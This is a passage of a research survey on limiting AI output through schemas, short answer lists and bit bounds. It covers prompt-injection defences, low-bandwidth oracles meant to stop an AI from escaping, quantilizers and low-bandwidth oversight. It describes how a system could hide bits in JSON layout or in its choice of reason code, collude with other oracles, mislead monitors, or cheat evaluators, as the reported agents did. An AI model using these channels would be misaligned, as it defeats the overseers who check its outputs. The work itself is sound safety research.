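Larger models also produce output that fits the schema but contains wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, without enforcing the schema. Every model's output passed the format check more than 84% of the time, but no model got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4 passed the format check 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the values right. The best result was 83.0% on ordinary text but only 23.7% on long meeting transcripts.

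These scores understate the models' accuracy somewhat, because a value counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. "United States" was marked wrong where the reference had "American", and so was a correct list in a different order. At least one schema included a free-text explanation, which a model would almost never match word for word. But some errors were real, such as adding a nationality that the source didn't support.

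Models that are only instructed to follow a schema can fail when the schema is very large. In *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted data from PDF documents under default settings. None produced a valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields. A schema for research papers had only 16 fields, but some papers cited more than 100 works and the outputs ran to about 23,000 tokens. Only 39% of these outputs were valid. Enforcing the schema would prevent formatting errors in such outputs but not truncation. On another kind of document, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed.

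### Counting what a schema admits

The size of an output space in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For required fields, one multiplies the numbers of permitted values or adds their bits:

| Field | Permitted values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2 | 1.0 |
| Risk level | 11 | 3.5 |
| Reason code | 8 | 3.0 |
| All three | 176 | 7.5 |
| Comment of 200 characters | 95^200 | 1,314 |

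A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each character can carry 6.57 bits. Adding one 200-character comment field therefore takes the schema from 7.5 bits to more than 1,300. Most of the possible comments would be gibberish, but a model might plausibly write roughly 10^37 of them. This estimate is based on the answers that Roger and Greenblatt measured, which had about 0.62 bits of entropy per character, or 123 bits for 200 characters.

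A single free-text field restores most of the output space that the schema removed, letting the system argue for its decision, flatter the reader or hide a message. Paraphrasing the text would remove some of the hidden information but leave the argument. Developers who need more detail can add reason codes instead, which expand the output space much less. Going from 8 codes to 1,000 adds only about 7 bits.

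Other fields need some care when counting:

- An optional field has one extra value, because the system can leave it out.
- A list of up to five reason codes has 37,449 versions, or 15.2 bits. If software removes repeats and sorts the list, only 219 versions remain, or 7.8 bits.
- A number without a maximum has no fixed limit at all.
- A pattern can admit values that make no sense. Two digits, a colon and two digits match 10,000 strings, but only 1,440 of them are times of day.

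The layout of the output can also carry information. JSON allows fields in any order and optional spaces after colons and commas. Three fields have six possible orders, and including or omitting a space after each of the three colons and two commas gives 32 combinations. That makes 192 layouts, or 7.6 bits, which would double the capacity of the loan schema without changing any of its values. Software can close this channel by reading the values and rewriting them in a standard layout before anyone sees the output.

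### Small-domain endorsement

Computer security researchers use the same kind of count to decide when an AI agent may act on text from an untrusted source. The danger is prompt injection, in which the agent obeys instructions in a web page or email as if they came from its user. One defense, information-flow control, labels every piece of data and restricts where it can go. Confidentiality labels keep secrets from unauthorized readers, and integrity labels keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted inputs (*SPA*, 2026).

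Strictly applied integrity labels would stop an agent from acting on anything it reads in an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this restriction by using two models. The main model plans and uses tools without seeing the untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools, and constrained decoding forces its answers into a schema. The system also records the type of each answer, so its security policy can treat a yes or no differently from open text. With suitable policies, the system stopped every attack in a standard set of tests.

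Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, build this idea into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. In one example, an agent uses the category of an incoming email as the subject line of its reply. The quarantined model picks the category from a fixed list, and the program then "endorses" it, or relabels it as trusted. The email's sender may trick the quarantined model into picking the wrong category, but can't insert their own text into the subject line. If the list has n categories, the sender can influence the subject line by at most log₂ n bits, which is three bits for eight categories.

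LLMbda can enforce this with a short function that compares the value with the list. A value on the list becomes trusted. Any other value passes through but stays untrusted, so sensitive tools reject it. The programmer must fix the list in advance, because an attacker who could add entries would defeat the limit. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved the log₂ n bound for their construction.

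Small-domain endorsement doesn't suit tasks such as paying a bill, where the agent must copy an account number from the bill and no short list contains every account number. Garby and colleagues let their agent endorse such numbers anyway, reasoning that the user had asked it to pay the bill in that file. In their tests with one model, the agent completed 75% of banking tasks when it could endorse values and 62.5% when it couldn't, although the margins of error were about 20 points or more.

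### Effects on accuracy

Evidence is mixed on whether enforcing a schema makes answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 simple problems each. Ray prompted the models for JSON in one condition and, in the other, used constrained decoding to enforce a schema that allowed only the answer.

| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
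|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, including malformed outputs | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Accuracy falls by 8.7 points if right answers in malformed outputs count, but by only one point if software has to be able to use the outputs. The last row shows a clearer change, which is that enforcement turned many visible failures into wrong answers in a valid format, as in the fraud example.

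Ray also had one of the models, with 1.5 billion parameters, turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All of its outputs were valid whether or not the schema was enforced, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

This result is hard to reconcile with the formula above. If the prompts were the same and the decoder permitted every text that the validity check accepts, correct entries could not have become less probable. One possible explanation is that the check ignores spacing and field order, while a decoder may allow only one layout and could therefore block the one in which the model would have written the correct entry. Another of Ray's models changed in accuracy when a different program enforced the same schema, so software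 differences do matter in some cases.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. The table gives accuracy on 200 school maths problems, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Lost through enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
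| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 3.4 points and raised them for two of the models. When JSON was enforced, Llama lost a quarter of the problems, while the result for gpt-oss-20b was noisy. In an earlier version of the test, Qwen scored only 27.2% on free text. Verma traced this to a length limit that cut off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer.

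Nguyen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from experiments that held the reasoning fixed. A model first reasoned in ordinary prose about a simple puzzle, joining the last letters of four names. It then extracted the final answer from that prose, with or without constrained decoding. The constraint raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points for all six models compared. Much of the benefit came from "validity constraints", which use knowledge of the task to exclude impossible answers, in this case any answer that wasn't exactly four letters long. Across all their tests, such constraints improved results by up to 17.4%.

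These findings are compatible. The theorem assumes that the reasoning is fixed and that answers in the wrong format get no credit. Verma kept the request for JSON the same but enforced the format from the first token, which can change what a model writes before it answers. A model that is only asked for JSON may still work through the problem first. This could explain much of Llama's loss, though Verma did not test it.

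Verma's results on tool calls, where a model requests an action such as a search, also fit the theorem. Two models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. Qwen3-8B produced valid calls 84.5% of the time, and enforcement raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. Masking alone therefore seems to do little harm when a model already writes in the required format and has room to think.

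### Reasoning first, then filling in the form

The usual remedy is to let the model reason before the format restricts its answer. Developers can put a reasoning field before the answer field, let the model write freely and then switch on constrained decoding, or have a second model turn the finished reasoning into the required fields. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't improve it.

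Ray compared some of these options in a small test with four models. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a reasoning field and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before any formatting. In Nguyen and colleagues' letter puzzle, the best model averaged 77% with a reasoning field and 91.6% with free reasoning followed by a constrained answer. Another model did better with the reasoning field (78.4% versus 73.5%), so developers have to test the model they plan to use. Using a second model nearly doubles the number of tokens, while switching modes within one answer adds fewer than 15.

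Free reasoning can contain any argument or hidden message, so it can undo the restriction if the evaluator reads it. If software deletes the reasoning and the evaluator receives only the three loan fields, the evaluator still faces 176 possible outputs. Training will shape the reasoning, because some lines of thought lead to higher-scoring fields, but it won't reward reasoning for sounding convincing.

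A second model that fills in the fields reads the reasoning, so a persuasive passage or a trigger string could mislead it, but that model can still pass on only one of the 176 outputs. If a loan officer reads the reasoning alongside the decision, the system can persuade the officer as freely as if there were no schema. The system can also send hidden messages again if another agent receives the reasoning or if the system rereads it in a later task.

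Deleting the reasoning can remove evidence of cheating, which appeared in the records of most of Prasad and colleagues' agents. Developers could instead show the reasoning to a separate monitor and withhold it from the evaluator that sets the score. The reasoning could still mislead the monitor, but training wouldn't reward this unless the monitor's verdict became part of the reward.

### Exploits that survive in valid fields

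A schema without free text prevents most kinds of persuasion. The loan system can't invent a quotation, adopt a confident tone or add legal jargon. It also can't submit the near-empty responses that fooled the judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Adding a text field to the schema makes all of these exploits possible again. A minimum length for the field wouldn't help much, since a model can fill it with something as meaningless as a row of numbers.

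Putting a program in a JSON field does not restrict the program. A grammar for the programming language would ensure valid syntax, but a fake compiler that returns stored answers can also have valid syntax. Plans are easier to restrict, because a schema can require each step to come from a short list of named actions. But ten steps with 20 possible actions each still allow about 10^13 plans, too many to check one by one.

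Output in a fixed schema can still carry hidden information through the choice of values. The 176-output schema cannot express the tone that revealed nationality in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, but if two reason codes both fit an application, the choice between them can carry one bit, which is enough to indicate whether the applicant belongs to a particular group.

The most important error that a fixed format still allows is a wrong value in a valid field. If the evaluator scores low risk levels too highly, the system can learn to report them, and all its outputs will pass the format check. Such errors may also be harder to notice than malformed text. Calendar software rejects an invalid entry, but it accepts a three-hour meeting that should have lasted 30 minutes. A schema that allowed only 15, 30 or 60 minutes would prevent that error, but the model could still wrongly choose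 15 or 60.

Ray recommends that developers track how often outputs are valid and, separately, how often valid outputs are wrong. They can also check fields against the original documents when the answers appear there. A "not sure" option helps only if the scoring makes it worth choosing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "not sure" earn 0, a system gains by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a system scores better on average by choosing "not sure" whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

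## Choosing from a short list of answers, and what a limit on bits guarantees

The simplest schema has a single field and a short list of permitted answers. The system can't explain its choice or argue for it, and people can consider every possible answer before the system picks one. Some researchers have proposed this restriction even for systems far more intelligent than people.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

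An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Its answers may still influence people by tricking, bribing or threatening them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for designs that are safe under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward if it escapes human control, and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write anything will write such an output.

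Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle still has an incentive to escape, but it can choose only from a list of outputs that people fix in advance, none of which would let it do so. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

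- **A safe list:** No answer on the list leads to escape.
- **A sealed box:** The oracle has no way to affect the world except through its answers.
- **Episodic reward:** The oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.
- **No collusion:** Two oracles can't combine their answers into a dangerous message. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads it.

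The list and the reward together define the question. If the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward can be (m − r)/(m − 1), where m is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's final rank. This ranges from 1 for the best choice to 0 for the worst. But investors might buy a company's shares because the oracle named it, which would make the answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. It earns a reward only in occasional episodes when nobody reads its answer and software checks it against events, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

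### Questions with short answers

In 2019, Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. One entry, "Bug Finder", asks for the most serious bug in a program. Each possible answer combines a location in the code with a type of bug, such as a buffer overflow. Experts search that location for that type of bug and reward the oracle according to how serious the bug is. A wrong answer mainly wastes their time. With 10,000 locations and four types, there are 40,000 possible answers, or 15.3 bits.

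Another entry asks the oracle to criticize a plan. People first list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks the one most worth pursuing. The people then pick another at random, spend equal time on both, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. The oracle can thus point to a flaw without writing a persuasive essay about it.

That entry shared the prize for low-bandwidth questions with Wei Dai's proposal for predicting crime, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020). Dai's oracle names a place on Earth and what to search there, such as a basement or a browser history. The list of possible answers is long, since dividing the Earth's surface into one-kilometre squares gives about 510 million locations. Much of the protection comes from checking the answer before acting on it. A false lead could still bring investigators to an innocent person's home.

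One commenter on the contest objected to arguments based on incentives because, even if manipulation doesn't increase an oracle's episodic reward, training might produce a model with some other goal. The designers would need evidence that training won't produce such a model. This objection applies to the assumptions about episodic reward and collusion, but not to the list itself, which software can enforce regardless of the model's goals.

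### The K times h bound

Designers can rarely be certain that every answer on a list is safe. A short list also limits the harm when some answers are dangerous. Suppose the list has K answers and answer i has an expected harm Hᵢ, which is never negative. A random pick then has an expected harm of

h = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_K)/K.

The harms add up to K × h, and no single one can exceed the total, so

Hᵢ ≤ K × h for every answer.

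The system therefore can't do more than K times the expected harm of a random pick, whatever its reasons for choosing and even if it knows more about the situation than its designers do. This bound holds in each situation separately, so it also holds on average. Unlike the earlier bound based on KL divergence, it requires no assumption about tails.

If a random pick has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the limits are as follows:

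| Permitted answers | Bits | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1% |
| 176 (the loan schema) | 7.5 | 17.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100% |

With a thousand answers, the bound gives no protection. The system reaches the bound only if a single answer accounts for all the harm in each situation, and if every answer is equally harmful, no choice is worse than a random one.

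To use the bound, designers have to know h, and people must react to the random answers as they would to the system's. If people double-check answers they know are random but follow the system's advice without question, a test with openly random answers will underestimate h. Testers could avoid this by presenting the random answers as the system's own.

Designers also need many trials. If n random answers in a row do no harm, designers can be about 95% confident that h is below 3/n. To limit the chance of disaster to 1%, they would need about 3,000 harmless trials for a list of ten answers and about 53,000 for the loan schema. Nobody can run such trials when a single failure would be a catastrophe. People then have to reason about each answer instead, which is easier with a short list.

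### Quantilizers

A similar bound applies to free-form output if the system doesn't always choose the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this kind of system and called it a "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

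A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take. It ranks them by how well they seem to serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q, following the base probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the expected harm under the base distribution is h, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most h/q. Choosing the best of K equally likely answers is the special case q = 1/K.

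Best-of-n has a similar limit. The n candidates have a total expected harm of n × h, and the system outputs only one of them, so its expected harm is at most n × h. This limit holds however many texts the system could have written.

In Gans's three-output example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose the overrated output C 4% of the time and the good output A 96% of the time. The average true reward would be 0.88, compared with 0.844 for best-of-4. With q = 0.02, the quantilizer would always choose C, and the average would fall to 0.4. Developers therefore still have to decide how hard to optimize.

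*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing suits cases where actions can be much worse than they appear but not much better. If losses can't exceed a known limit, taking the action that looks best, or imitating the base distribution, may give a better guarantee. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. If the base is a language model's ordinary output, h includes whatever harm that model already does.

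### Repeated questions

One loan report carries up to 7.5 bits, so 100 reports carry up to about 750 bits. That is close to the 783 bits of entropy that Roger and Greenblatt measured in an average answer to an open-ended instruction. Over enough reports, a system limited to short answers can therefore convey as much as it could in one free-form answer.

The risk from repeated answers depends on whether their harms are separate. If each loan decision can harm only its own applicant, the expected harms add up. With ten permitted answers and an h of 0.001%, the expected harm is at most 0.01% per decision and at most 1% over 100 decisions.

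If the answers can combine into a message, the designers have to treat the whole series as a single choice. Suppose exactly one of the roughly 10^225 possible series of 100 loan reports spells out a dangerous message. A random choice would almost certainly miss that series, but a system could deliberately produce it every time. Here K × h is 1, so the bound gives no protection.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the resulting policy, but it too assumes that costs are independent. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise breaking a large question into small ones and checking each answer before asking the next. This works for finding bugs one at a time, but not for a plan whose steps make sense only together.

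### When one bit can do serious harm

In the contest, Armstrong gave the example of asking an oracle which of his friends would surprise him most in the next two weeks. He argued that choosing a friend gave the oracle only "three bits or so of optimisation power". *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains why counting bits can give false reassurance.

The note builds on a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, and the program's owner receives only a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. If the customer can't prevent this, she can at least limit the number of bits the bill can carry.

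Nothing makes an ordinary program leak the most damaging fact rather than a random fragment of the data. Schroeder de Witt instead considers a program and an owner that both reason strategically and share enough background knowledge to recognize which fact matters most. They don't need to use any bits to agree on which fact to send, so the bill only has to convey whether that fact is true. A single bit can reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis or belongs to a protected group.

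According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on information supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The last condition is easy to meet when the harm depends on a large amount of data. For example, a thief who obtained 750 bits of an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, would have almost nothing. The condition is much harder to meet when a single fact is enough to cause harm. If 1% of applicants belong to a persecuted group, membership has an entropy of only 0.08 bits per applicant. A free choice between two reason codes can carry a full bit, which is enough to reveal whether an applicant belongs to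 the group.

This argument is conceptual, and Schroeder de Witt doesn't claim that the communication involved is new. Existing theories of information leakage already weigh a leak by its value to an attacker. The note cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without communicating, as evidence that the conditions can fail in practice. Some of its other evidence is preliminary, and none of it shows how often deployed systems send such signals.

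A short answer can also do great harm by influencing a decision, since one bit is enough to choose between two policies whose consequences may differ enormously. One contest entry has an oracle choose the best course of action from a list that people have written. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI were about to emerge and would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle would advise against any action that might stop that AI.

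The K times h bound avoids this objection because it measures harm directly. Suppose the system that reviews loans can choose between two interchangeable reason codes and uses one of them to mark members of the persecuted group. A hidden partner reads the reports and acts against every marked member. Random codes would expose half of the members, or 0.5% of all applicants, so h is 0.5%. The bound is 2 × 0.5% = 1%, which equals the harm the system does by marking every member correctly.

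But the calculation works only because h includes what the partner would do after reading a random code. Testers who didn't know about the partner might see no harm from random codes and conclude that h was zero. Designers need to know who will read the answers and what those readers could do with them. Without that knowledge, keeping K small limits how much more harm the system can do than a random pick, but it doesn't limit how much harm either can do.

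### How much ten bits can convey

A restriction to a few bits also limits how useful a system can be. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much a strong model can help a weaker one by answering only "yes" or "no". They used two models from the Claude 4.5 family, the small Haiku and the large Opus:

1. Haiku tries to solve a problem.
2. It writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether it applied a tax rate to the right items.
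3. Opus answers each question with one bit.
4. Haiku revises its solution.

The experiment covered eight benchmarks in maths, science and programming. Opus's written solutions averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the benchmark. If every token were equally likely, that would be roughly 2,700 to 18,000 bits, so ten bits is a tiny fraction of a typical solution. The table shows the share of problems Haiku solved after revising, counting only those that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve.

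| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers | Opus writes and answers the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
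| Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

When Opus answered its questions, Haiku recovered 23% to 72% of these problems on the five easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the three harder ones. But Haiku did nearly as well on most benchmarks when it answered the questions itself. Compared with Haiku's own answers, Opus's ten bits raised the recovery rate by nine points on geometry and changed it by between −4 and +6 points elsewhere. Much of the improvement therefore came from making Haiku check its work. In 31% of the successful revisions, Opus had answered "yes" to every question.

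Opus also saw the correct solution while answering, so the results may overstate how well it would do without an answer key. Having Opus write the questions helped more on programming and expert-level problems, but those questions are free text from the stronger model and could carry far more than ten bits. Rinberg and colleagues used this version to estimate what a better questioner could achieve, not to limit Opus's output.

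The main difficulty was asking the right questions. Sometimes Haiku asked about every step of a solution whose basic approach was wrong, so Opus confirmed the steps and the error remained. On programming problems, Haiku often asked about side issues, such as whether to handle negative inputs, instead of the bug. Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 100 improved results only slightly and inconsistently. All the benchmarks had answers that could be checked, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test advice or creative writing.

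Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations. By the K times h bound, if random answers led Haiku to write something disastrous 0.1% of the time, a hostile Opus could in principle make it do so every time. Rinberg and colleagues mention, but did not test, another scheme in which the weaker model writes several solutions and the stronger one picks the best. With 16 solutions, the choice takes four bits, and the expected harm is at most 16 times that of the weaker model's ordinary output. If developers trust the weaker model, choosing among its solutions may be a better use of a few bits than asking it for good questions.

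### Limiting what the overseer reads

Developers can also restrict what reaches the evaluator. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) discusses this idea in connection with Christiano's proposal for training AI systems. An overseer solves a large task by dividing it among copies of itself or AI assistants, and a new model learns to do what the whole group does. A message such as a misleading philosophical argument or a threat could corrupt one overseer, which might then pass it on to others.

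A low-bandwidth overseer reads only messages from a limited set, and can pass other information along without looking at it. Christiano speculated that a set of 10^8 messages would probably be safe and one of 10^30 probably unsafe. Saunders translates this range into about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters. Checking the whole smaller set is just about possible, since a thousand people working full time would need about ten months at one minute per message.

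Saunders notes that one could record the overseer's response to every permitted message and replace the person with the resulting table. The restriction therefore limits what overseers can do. If no combination of such tables, however large, can do a task, then low-bandwidth overseers can't do it either.

The main objection, which Saunders credits to Wei Dai, is that people have implicit knowledge they can use only when they see a whole task. A translator may know how to translate a sentence without being able to explain the choice in small steps, and would do worse if shown only fragments. Low-bandwidth oversight can't use this knowledge, so people would first have to work out explicit methods for tasks they now do by intuition.

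Christiano accepted that such overseers would translate less well, but thought they could learn to use human translators' work safely. He also suggested that explicit reasoning could replace some kinds of intuition. In a game he had played three times, two debaters disagreed about what a picture showed and supported their claims with simpler and simpler ones, until the judge had to look at only one pixel. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Three games are little evidence, and a picture is a favourable case because its pixels are fixed facts that a judge can check one at a time. The right tone for a translated sentence, by contrast, may depend on the whole page around it.
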